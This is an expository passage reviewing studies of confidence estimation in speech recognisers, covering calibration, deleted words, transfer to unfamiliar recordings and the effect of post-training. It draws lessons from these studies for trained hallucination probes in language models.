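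Right-or-wrong labels give a misspelling and a completely different word the same score. *ASR Confidence Estimation using True Class Lexical Similarity Score* (Nagarathna, Raj and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a graded label, which multiplies the average probability the recogniser gave the correct tokens by the spelling similarity between the recognised word and the correct one. If the speaker said "hello" and the recogniser wrote "hallo", one letter in five differs, so the similarity is 0.8. If the average probability of the correct tokens is 0.5, the label is 0.4 instead of 0.

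On Hindi speech, the module trained on graded labels had an ECE of 0.011, compared with 0.192 for a module trained on right-or-wrong labels and 0.270 for softmax probabilities. On English audiobooks, with a different recogniser, graded labels again gave a better ECE (0.012 against 0.096) but a much worse NCE (0.260 against 0.690). Graded labels give a correct word less than 1 if the recogniser was unsure of it, which probably limits NCE. The study doesn't report how well either module ranked correct words above wrong ones.

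### Temperature and entropy instead of a module

A developer may be able to get much of the benefit without training a network. In *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021) computed confidence from the token probabilities of a recogniser trained on audiobooks. They compared the log-probability of the most likely token with the negative entropy over all 5,000 tokens. On labelled words, they fitted only a temperature and two constants that turn the score into a probability.

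They also compared ways of combining token scores into a word score. Suppose each token in a three-token word has a probability of 0.9, and a one-token word has a probability of 0.85. Averaging the log-probabilities gives −0.11 for the longer word and −0.16 for the shorter one, so the longer word scores higher. Summing them gives −0.32 and −0.16, so the shorter word scores higher.

Adding up the token scores for each word worked significantly better than averaging them, because words with more tokens were more often wrong. Recognisers of the 1990s instead made more errors on short words. The difference may be due to the vocabulary, since end-to-end systems tend to split rare words into several tokens, and rare words are hard to recognise.

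These are the AUROCs on TED-LIUM talks, with scores added up over each word:

| Token score | Unchanged | With temperature | With temperature and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
| Negative entropy | 0.776 | 0.835 | 0.855 |

Entropy was better than log-probability only after temperature scaling. Without scaling, entropy penalised long words too heavily. Dropout here means running the recogniser 64 times with random parts switched off and averaging the probabilities, so the last improvement takes much more computation.

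The temperature was set using other TED-LIUM talks, which suited the test. These results also can't be compared directly with Li and colleagues' because the recognisers, recordings and metrics differ. Nagarathna and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same Hindi recordings, but with a different entropy-based score. That score had an ECE of 0.242, somewhat worse than the 0.192 of the module trained on right-or-wrong labels.

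### Whether the scores help people find errors

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine current recognisers, including Whisper and services from Amazon and Google, on 90 three-minute English recordings. AUROCs for single words ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody would know in practice, only 41% to 55% of flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36% to 64% of the errors.

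Whisper's AUROC was 0.83. Its flags were correct 48% of the time and caught 54% of its errors. In a transcript with 30 wrong words, a detector like this would find about 16, miss 14 and flag about 18 correct words. Semantic entropy's AUROC on trivia questions is similar, at about 0.8, so a chatbot that underlined doubtful answers might also miss many wrong answers and underline many correct ones.

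Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts while the recording played. The participants worked once without highlighting, once with about 4% of words underlined and once with 13% to 21% underlined. They reduced the word error rate by 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, and the differences were not significant.

The lighter highlighting raised the odds that participants changed an error by a factor of 2.6, but the overall result stayed the same, perhaps because they paid less attention to errors that weren't highlighted. Participants couldn't replay the audio, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit for people with more time.

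### Words that the recogniser leaves out

Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 deletions, about 2% of all aligned words, from their analysis because words the recogniser drops have no confidence score.

Deletions can be a much larger problem on unfamiliar recordings. In *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018) applied a Swahili recogniser trained on telephone calls to news and topical broadcasts. Deletions rose from 8.3% of the spoken words to 19.0%, while substitutions stayed at about 24%. In an example from telephone speech, selecting transcripts by average confidence reduced every kind of error up to a confidence of 0.8. Above that, the share of deleted words rose again, so the transcripts with the highest confidence scores can also be missing the most words.

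*Detecting deletions in ASR output* (Seigel and Woodland, 2014) introduced the task of predicting these gaps. Ragni and colleagues used a neural network for this task that processes the transcript in both directions. For each word, the network estimates the probability that the word is correct and the probability that something is missing before the next word. Another output estimates the probability of a gap at the beginning of the transcript.

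Finding gaps was harder than finding wrong words. Across three languages, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.74 for gaps after a word and 0.83 to 0.85 for word correctness. The gap scores were still slightly useful for choosing training data. The researchers subtracted five times the gap probability from each word's confidence, so a word with a confidence of 0.9 and a gap probability of 0.1 would score 0.4. A recogniser trained on transcripts selected this way deleted 23.7% of words instead of 25.5%, and its total error rate was 41.7% instead of 42.0%.

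That network could predict only whether a gap existed. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence*, estimated the number of missing words in each gap with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. An expected count of 0.3, for example, implies a 26% chance that at least one word is missing. With expected numbers of deletions $D$, insertions $I$ and substitutions $S$ in a transcript of $L$ words, the estimated word error rate is

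$$\frac{D + I + S}{L + D - I}$$

For ten words with one expected substitution and two expected deletions, this gives 3/12, or 25%. Ignoring deletions would give 10%.

On Google voice searches, training the confidence module to predict deletions reduced the typical error in estimates of an utterance's accuracy from 0.226 to 0.216. Training it to predict whether the whole utterance was right as well reduced the error to 0.213. In one example, the recogniser dropped the street name "Upsal" and wrote "absolut" for the next word, "at". The ordinary module gave "absolut" a confidence of 0.62, while the module trained on both extra tasks gave it 0.24. Nagarathna and colleagues still listed missing words as future work in 2025.

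Language models also leave things out. An answer about a medicine can contain only true sentences but fail to mention a dangerous interaction. Token probabilities, SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores and semantic entropy computed claim by claim would miss this, because they score only the text present. Sampling could expose some omissions, much as a confusion network can show that a word may be missing. If eight of ten sampled answers mention the interaction and the displayed one doesn't, a detector could flag the difference.

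Labels for training such a detector would be hard to produce. A transcript should contain every spoken word, whereas a good summary leaves out most of its source, so someone would have to decide which omissions count as errors.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

With an added language model, the recogniser became more accurate but its confidence scores became less calibrated. Something similar happens to language models during post-training, which turns a base model trained only to predict text into an assistant. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a 2023 model, for the finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

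Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measured confidence using the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
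|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and presenting the question in the chat format added another 0.027. The models also gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. The difference averaged 0.16 when the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the word "true".

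Higher accuracy doesn't seem to cause overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and their accuracy did not correlate with their calibration error.

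Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to 0.673, so training on text pushes the model towards calibration, while training that rewards preferred answers does not. Text training should have this effect only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing, which is hard when it has to reason first. The researchers prove part of the argument and support the rest with weaker results and experiments.

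In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the better answer in each of many pairs.

However, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that fine-tuning on examples made models overconfident on MMLU. Label smoothing reduced the problem with little effect on accuracy, but it helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 much less than the 8-billion one. In the speech experiment, label smoothing also made the recogniser's ranking worse. The same could happen in language models, and calibration metrics alone wouldn't reveal it.

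Another definition of calibration gives a different result. *Entropy calibration* compares a model's uncertainty about the text it generates with its average log loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning reduced this calibration error in every model family tested except Llama 3, where a technical fault may explain the exception. Entropy calibration doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so this result isn't strong evidence about hallucination detection.

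Ranking matters more for finding wrong answers, and post-training may affect it less. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B further in three ways on the same seven tasks. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, rewards a model for good answers. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model if its answer was correct.

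| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell in both cases and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the confidences are no more informative. Qwen3-4B had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show the effect of that earlier training. It does show that fine-tuning can improve both calibration and ranking, at least on the training tasks.

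Calibration made a practical difference when Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents for trivia questions if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which the original model looked up documents only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. For the fine-tuned version, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model searched.

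Confidence is also harder to interpret in models that reason before answering. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports ECEs above 0.3 on mathematics for every model tested, and finds that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers increased overconfidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that confidence after reinforcement learning is informative only once the model has committed to a line of reasoning. After on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own outputs, confidence is useful early in the reasoning but can later be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, choosing between sampled answers by confidence in only the informative part of the reasoning improved accuracy by 6.1 percentage points over a majority vote.

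## Trained estimators on unfamiliar recordings

The confidence modules of the early 2020s beat softmax probabilities on recordings like those they were trained on. However, a trained estimator can learn patterns that hold only in its training data. For example, a module trained on audiobooks might learn that "gonna" is usually a recognition error and then wrongly flag it throughout a telephone call.

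### From audiobooks to talks and telephone calls

A small change in the recorded material did little harm. In their 2020 study, Li and colleagues applied a module trained on audiobooks to newspaper articles read aloud, which had new speakers and a different vocabulary. The module still outperformed softmax, with a word-level PR-AUC of 0.970 against 0.935 and an NCE of 0.280 against 0.230.

In their follow-up, Li and colleagues moved from audiobooks to TED-LIUM talks and Switchboard telephone calls. Most of the talks are well prepared but more casual than an audiobook, and the calls are spontaneous conversations with lower sound quality. The recogniser was trained on 57,700 hours of audiobooks without transcripts and 100 hours with them. Li and colleagues then froze it and trained two estimators on the same 100 hours. One scored individual words, and the other estimated the chance that a whole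 utterance was free of errors, so it could also account for dropped words.

| EER | Utterances, softmax | Utterances, trained | Words, softmax | Words, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder audiobooks | 38.6% | 18.4% | 19.9% | 15.4% |
| Talks | 47.7% | 23.2% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Telephone calls | 36.6% | 28.4% | 20.2% | 18.6% |

For utterances, the trained estimator halved the EER on audiobooks and talks but cut it by only 23% on calls. For words, it cut the EER by about a quarter on audiobooks and talks and by 8% on calls. Softmax had a lower EER on calls than on talks, so the calls weren't harder for every method, and the trained estimators themselves were less effective on them.

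The trained estimator did better at the confident end of the scale. Of the 200 call utterances with the highest softmax confidence, 57.5% contained an error, compared with 23% of the 200 that the trained estimator rated highest. A developer choosing automatic transcripts to train on would still benefit a lot from using the estimator, even on calls.

### How much of the decline comes from extra errors

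The trained estimator's PR-AUC for utterances fell from 0.88 on the harder audiobooks to 0.71 on talks and 0.52 on calls. The chance level, which is the share of error-free utterances, also fell, from 0.55 to 0.28 and 0.17, so the lower scores alone don't show that the estimator got much worse.

To separate the two effects, suppose the estimator had kept its EER of 18.4% on the calls. At that threshold it accepts 81.6% of the error-free utterances and 18.4% of the others. Its precision on the audiobooks, where 54.8% of utterances are error-free, is

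$$\frac{0.548 \times 0.816}{0.548 \times 0.816 + 0.452 \times 0.184} \approx 0.84$$

On the calls, where only 17.3% are error-free, the same detector would have a precision of 0.48. With its actual EER of 28.4%, its precision is 0.35. Nearly three-quarters of the drop at this threshold therefore comes from the recogniser making more errors, and the rest from worse ranking.

Whether PR-AUC rises or falls on unfamiliar recordings can depend on whether correct or wrong words are the positives. Oneață and colleagues scored words by their token log-probabilities on audiobooks, where the recogniser's word error rate was 2.7%, and on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, where it was 28.6%. The PR-AUC for correct words fell from 0.99 to 0.78, while the PR-AUC for wrong words rose from 0.22 to 0.49. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.65, so the log-probabilities ranked words less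 well on Common Voice. Nobody had trained them to detect errors, so a decline on new data is not specific to trained estimators.

### Better ranking with worse calibration

Li and colleagues also measured calibration, after fitting a correction curve to held-out development recordings.

| Word confidence | NCE, talks | ECE, talks | NCE, calls | ECE, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.168 | 0.062 | 0.264 | 0.061 |
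| Trained module | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.338 | 0.013 |
| Trained module with unlabelled target data | 0.347 | 0.019 | 0.469 | 0.008 |

On the talks, the module ranked words better than softmax and had a lower ECE, but its NCE was worse. It probably gave a few wrong words a confidence close to 1, which hurts NCE far more than ECE. The module didn't have this problem on the calls, even though they differ more from audiobooks than the talks do, so calibration didn't simply get worse as the recordings became less like audiobooks.

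A larger loss of accuracy can make every score badly calibrated. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* tests four estimators trained on audiobooks. The recogniser's word error rate was 4.6% on clean audiobooks and 45.8% on American speakers from Common Voice. The table gives results for two of the estimators, the small network that uses five numbers from the search and a larger module that also uses the recogniser's internal state.

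| Word confidence | AUROC, audiobooks | AUROC, Common Voice | NCE, audiobooks | NCE, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.931 | 0.792 | 0.336 | −0.485 |
| Five-number network | 0.899 | 0.778 | 0.356 | −0.198 |
| Larger module | 0.912 | 0.772 | 0.325 | −0.327 |

Softmax ranked words best on both collections. The trained estimators were better calibrated on Common Voice, but all of them did worse than using the average accuracy as the confidence score for every word.

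Training on labelled examples from the new collection fixed most of this for the five-number network. When the researchers trained it on 20,000 Common Voice utterances without changing the recogniser, its AUROC rose to 0.891 and its NCE to 0.412. The inputs were the same five numbers, so they already contained the information, and the network trained on audiobooks had weighted them wrongly. The larger module improved to an AUROC of 0.862. Two simpler modules became better calibrated, but their ranking performance hardly changed.

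Softmax probabilities aren't a safe alternative on unfamiliar recordings. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) examines the 100 noisy recordings on which the smallest version of Whisper was most confident. The model's word error rate on them was 83.6%, higher than on the full test set. Huo and colleagues found that a medium-sized Whisper's probabilities still gave some warning of errors within a certain range of noise. Its word error rate began to rise quickly below a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, but its calibration stayed fairly stable until somewhere between −5 and −10 decibels. With louder noise, both got worse.

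### Learning from recordings without transcripts

Transcribing new recordings by hand is expensive, so Li and colleagues looked for ways to use untranscribed target recordings. They first had the recogniser transcribe each recording as well as it could. Then they hid parts of the sound, had the recogniser produce eight new hypotheses, and labelled each word by whether it matched the first transcript.

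Suppose the recogniser writes "we moved to Dayton" from the full recording and "we moved to date in" when part of the last word is hidden. The words "date" and "in" get the label 0, and the module learns what the recogniser's internal state looks like when it fails to recognise speech of this kind. But if the speaker said "Clayton" and the recogniser writes "Dayton" both times, the wrong word gets the label 1.

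Li and colleagues mixed this data with the labelled audiobooks in a 1:9 ratio. They also trained a separate language model on text from the target domain, such as transcripts of other talks, and gave its probabilities to the estimators as an extra input.

| Added for the talks | EER, utterances | EER, words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Unlabelled recordings | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Text | 22.0% | 18.6% |
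| Both | 19.2% | 16.1% |

The recordings helped much more than the text, which on its own slightly worsened the word scores.

On the calls, adding both cut the EER from 28.4% to 22.8% for utterances and from 18.6% to 14.8% for words, a bigger improvement than on the talks. This is surprising because the labels for the calls were probably much worse. The recogniser got 28.3% of the words wrong on the test calls, and if it did about as badly on the training calls, the module learned from many wrong words labelled as right. The labels were evidently still useful even though they showed only whether the output was stable, perhaps because many recognition errors are unstable.

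The extra data cut the EER for utterances from 25.6% to 23.1% even when the recogniser's own pretraining had included the calls.

### Fine-tuning Whisper to check transcripts

*Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses a second copy of Whisper as the estimator, instead of adding a small module to a recogniser. The researchers replaced the copy's last layer, which computes token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. They then gave the model a recording with a finished transcript and trained it to predict whether each word was correct, leaving the part that processes the sound unchanged.

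They did this with the largest version of Whisper and with the smallest, called tiny. For comparison, they trained a confidence module of the usual kind from scratch, using the internal state and probabilities of the recogniser. All three estimators learned from about 1,700 hours of English recordings from Common Voice, and in the main experiment all of them judged transcripts that Whisper-large had written. These are the AUROCs:

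| Test set | Word error rate | Softmax | Module | Tiny | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (training domain) | 10.1% | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.6% | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 5.3% | 0.809 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| VoxPopuli, European Parliament | 7.1% | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| CHiME-6, dinner parties | 25.5% | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
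| Fleurs, sentences read aloud | 6.3% | 0.764 | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
| French audiobooks | 8.6% | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.810 | 0.896 |
| Italian audiobooks | 17.7% | 0.728 | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.851 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.863 |

The module had a higher AUROC than softmax on only four of the nine datasets, although Aggarwal and colleagues write that it outperformed softmax on all of them. Its AUROC was lower on VoxPopuli, Fleurs and the French, Italian and Portuguese datasets, though the gap in French is negligible. With errors as positives, however, its PR-AUC was lower than that of softmax only in Italian and Portuguese, and its NCE was lower only in Italian.

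On familiar recordings, the module had a slightly higher AUROC than softmax (0.884 against 0.862). That lead disappeared on the eight unfamiliar sets, where the module averaged 0.746 and softmax 0.752. Most of the module's 0.138 decline would have happened anyway, because softmax, which has no separate confidence training, fell by 0.110.

The pattern is hard to explain by how much the recordings differ from Common Voice. The module beat softmax on noisy dinner-party conversations but lost on Fleurs, which, like Common Voice, consists of sentences read aloud. Some of the results may instead reflect the test data. The recogniser made few errors on VoxPopuli, yet even the fine-tuned Whisper-large reached only 0.773 there, possibly because the reference transcripts contain mistakes.

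The fine-tuned Whisper-large had the highest AUROC on all nine sets and also had the best scores on the other three metrics. Tiny had a higher AUROC than the module on every set except Italian, where it was worse on all four metrics. It fell below softmax on VoxPopuli, Italian and Portuguese.

### Pretraining, size or inputs

The fine-tuned Whisper tiny did better than the module on unfamiliar recordings even though it is smaller. Tiny has 39 million parameters and the module has 96 million, not counting another network that encodes alternative transcripts for the module. Tiny's average AUROC on the eight unfamiliar sets was 0.801. The fine-tuned Whisper large used the same method and averaged 0.869, so size does seem to matter between the two Whisper models.

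Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Whisper had learned from 680,000 hours of speech before they fine-tuned it, whereas the module started from random weights and may have picked up patterns specific to Common Voice. A side experiment supports this explanation. Whisper normally uses only the words before a token, but the words after it should also help when checking a finished transcript, so the researchers let the model use both. This lowered the average AUROC on the English sets from 0.881 to 0.854 for the large version and from 0.840 to 0.789 for tiny, though the gap narrowed as training went on. The change apparently disrupted what the model had learned in pretraining, and the extra context did not make up for that, at least in a short training run.

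But the module's inputs also came from a pretrained model, Whisper-large, and that was evidently not enough. If pretraining is the explanation, it probably matters most in the part of the network that compares the sound with the words.

Another possible explanation is the difference in inputs. The module relies on the recogniser's probabilities and internal state, and the same values can mean different things on different recordings, as they did in Gillick and colleagues' regressions. Tiny receives only the recording and the transcript, and matching the two is much the same task for any recording. Separating the two explanations would require training a copy of tiny from random weights on the same inputs, which Aggarwal and colleagues don't report doing.

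Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, did vary the inputs. They trained a regression to estimate the number of wrong words in a transcript. Its inputs were the transcript's disagreement with one from a strong second recogniser and a measure of how well the text matched the sound. The table shows the estimates' average error in words.

| Inputs | Familiar data | New data | New recogniser | Both new |
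|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Without the sound match | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Without the second recogniser | 3.13 | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.33 |

The second recogniser made the estimates three times as accurate but had little effect on how well they transferred. Even without it, the error grew by only 6% when both the data and the recogniser were new. This may be because Waheed and colleagues trained on a mixture of benchmarks that included audiobooks, talks, meetings and company earnings calls, whereas the estimators in the other experiments each learned from one collection. Good inputs may therefore raise accuracy on both familiar and new recordings, and varied training data may limit how much accuracy drops on the new ones.

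A second recogniser's output is less useful as a reference when that recogniser is inaccurate. On new data and a new recogniser, the estimator's error was 2.09 words when the reference recogniser had an average word error rate of 51%, and 1.40 words when the rate was 17.8%.

### Checking another company's recogniser

An estimator can also fail because the recogniser changes. Park, Chen and Hain (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, trained a model on Whisper's transcripts of talks to estimate an utterance's word error rate from its sound and text. On other talks transcribed by Whisper, the correlation between the estimated and true error rates was 0.88. On talks transcribed by four other recognisers, it was between 0.54 and 0.67.

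Aggarwal and colleagues ran a similar test with an unnamed company's transcription service, which supplies its own confidence scores. They used the harder LibriSpeech recordings and did no further training.

| Confidence score | AUROC | NCE | PR-AUC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's own | 0.862 | 0.296 | 0.510 |
| Tiny | 0.821 | 0.219 | 0.429 |
| Large | 0.938 | 0.526 | 0.747 |

The large version therefore doesn't need transcripts written by the same model. It may work because it recognises speech well, like the strong second recogniser in Waheed and colleagues' experiment. The tiny version has the same inputs and the same kind of pretraining but is a much weaker recogniser, and it did worse than the service's own scores. The test covers only one service and one set of audiobooks, so it can't show how often the large version would do better than a service's own scores.

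Park and colleagues trained their estimator on artificial errors to try to make it independent of any recogniser. They took correct transcripts, deleted some words, inserted others and replaced some with words that sound similar. Compared with the best estimator trained on a real recogniser's output, training on artificial errors raised the average correlation from 0.61 to 0.68 on meetings and from 0.56 to 0.67 on telephone calls. On newspaper text read aloud, it lowered the correlation from 0.53 to 0.36.

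They also varied the number of artificial errors, which shows the effect of error rate alone. On the meetings, where recognisers got about 41% of words wrong, the typical error of the estimates was 0.35 after training with error rates of 2% to 20%, and 0.28 after training with rates of 42% to 60%. The correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. An estimator trained with too few errors gives values that are too low, but it can still rank the utterances about as well.

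### Predictions for hallucination detectors

If hallucination detectors behave like these estimators, a probe trained on one set of questions should keep its advantage over token probabilities on similar questions and sometimes lose it on others. A developer can't reliably predict where that will happen from how different the questions look, so they will need some labelled answers from the new task. They should also score those answers with an untrained method for comparison, because a drop in the probe's AUROC may only mean that the new questions are harder for any method to judge.

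On a new task, a probe's scores will probably often be miscalibrated even when they still rank answers well, especially if the language model is much more or less accurate than on the old task. Recalibration could help in that case, but not if the probe has begun to rank false answers above true ones.

Training on varied questions and on unlabelled questions from the new task should both reduce the loss. A developer could copy Li and colleagues' method by comparing a model's ordinary answers with its answers to altered prompts. This should teach a probe to recognise unstable answers, but it will probably do little to detect falsehoods that the model repeats every time, because the method labels them as right.

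A large pretrained model that reads the question and the answer should transfer better than a small probe trained on one model's activations. Hayes and colleagues' estimator, Pinocchio, fits this prediction so far, since it still ranked answers fairly well when they came from models not used in its training. The advantage should be smaller for questions answered from memory, where the estimator has no recording or source to check the answer against.

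## Trained hallucination probes on unfamiliar questions

Hallucination probes are the language model counterpart of the recogniser's confidence module. On questions like those in their training data, they usually rank answers better than untrained scores do. On other questions, their performance ranges from equally good to no better than random guessing, and how different the questions look from the training data poorly predicts how well the probes will do.

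### How a probe is built

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe takes the hidden state $h_i$ of token $i$ from one layer and computes

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. That makes 4,097 parameters, against about 700,000 in Li and colleagues' confidence module.

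Like that module, a probe leaves the main system unchanged and learns from examples of that system's errors. But when the language model answers from memory, the probe has nothing like the module's summary of the relevant sound.

An early probe called SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is a small neural network that scores a whole statement. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) used the tokens that contain the exact answer, such as "Paris" in a full sentence, and found that such detectors did not generalize to other datasets without further training. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) compared exact-answer tokens with the last token on three models and three datasets. The average AUROC was 0.754 for the exact answer and 0.768 for the last token, so locating the answer did not help there.

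In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score each name, date or citation as the model writes it. To label their training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for evidence of each entity. They counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or found too little information.

Often only one token of an invented entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may lie in the last two digits. Obeso and colleagues therefore minimised a mixture of two penalties:

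$$(1-\omega)\,L_{\text{token}} + \omega\,L_{\text{max}}$$

$L_{\text{token}}$ is the same kind of penalty that trains the confidence module, but tokens inside entities count ten times as much as the rest. $L_{\text{max}}$ applies the penalty only to the highest-scoring token of each entity. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from every token and later from the highest-scoring ones. If the three tokens of a date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the date gets a score of 0.9, whereas Li and colleagues' module would average them to 0.4.

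A second version of the probe also fine-tunes the language model with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to its layers. This fine-tuning can change what the model writes. With an extra penalty on changes to the token probabilities, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's output stayed almost the same. The probe's AUROC on long answers was then 0.890, compared with 0.894 for the standard LoRA probe.

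### Results on familiar questions

Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on long factual answers (LongFact) and short trivia answers (TriviaQA). The medical questions in HealthBench and the mathematics problems in MATH were new to the probes. The table gives AUROCs for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In each case, it includes only the best of three untrained scores: semantic entropy, token entropy and perplexity, which is higher when the model gives its own tokens lower probabilities.

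| Test data | Best untrained, 8B / 70B | Linear probe, 8B / 70B | LoRA probe, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.760 / 0.714 | 0.854 / 0.867 | 0.894 / 0.905 |
| TriviaQA | 0.938 / 0.842 | 0.918 / 0.948 | 0.965 / 0.983 |
| HealthBench (new) | 0.665 / 0.647 | 0.856 / 0.873 | 0.896 / 0.906 |
| MATH (new) | 0.852 / 0.793 | 0.845 / 0.864 | 0.885 / 0.875 |

The probes clearly led on long answers, but on trivia the smaller model's linear probe did slightly worse than token entropy. Even the LoRA probes caught only 68% to 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact answers when they flagged 10% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

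In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the probe's advantage also depended on the questions. They averaged the hidden states of tokens selected by the model's uncertainty and compared a probe on this average with the model's log-probabilities. On TriviaQA, the average AUROC was 0.790 for the probe and 0.785 for the log-probabilities. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, the averages were 0.743 and 0.578. This fits Simhi and colleagues' finding that probes detect a model's confident errors better than confidence scores do. However, an untrained score based on Gemma's logits reached 0.790 on TruthfulQA, higher than any of the probes. Selecting tokens by uncertainty didn't help overall, as this probe and a probe on the last token both averaged 0.768 across all nine combinations of model and dataset.

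The highest figures come from an easier test. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models ready-made true and false answers, which they call paired examples, instead of having the models write their own. Logistic regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, had an average AUROC of 0.952. The best untrained score, the model's own estimate of whether the answer was true, had 0.660. This comparison favours the probe because untrained scores such as perplexity are meant for text the model itself produced.

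Much of the probe's success came from a single direction in the hidden states. Let $\mu_1$ be the average hidden state for false answers and $\mu_0$ the average for true ones. Scoring each answer only by its position along the difference,

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

gave an AUROC of 0.834. When Lee and colleagues removed this direction from the hidden states, the AUROC of logistic regression fell to 0.499, and they concluded that the direction is necessary for detection. But this result was guaranteed. After the removal, the two groups have the same average, and the best-fitting weights for a logistic regression are then all zero. A nonlinear probe on the remaining information would be a better test.

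### New topics and new answer lengths

Obeso and colleagues' linear probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, while the untrained scores got worse. The smaller model's probe beat the best untrained score by 0.094 on LongFact and by 0.191 on HealthBench. On mathematics, where answers contain few named entities, the same probe was slightly behind semantic entropy, but the larger model's probe still led by 0.071.

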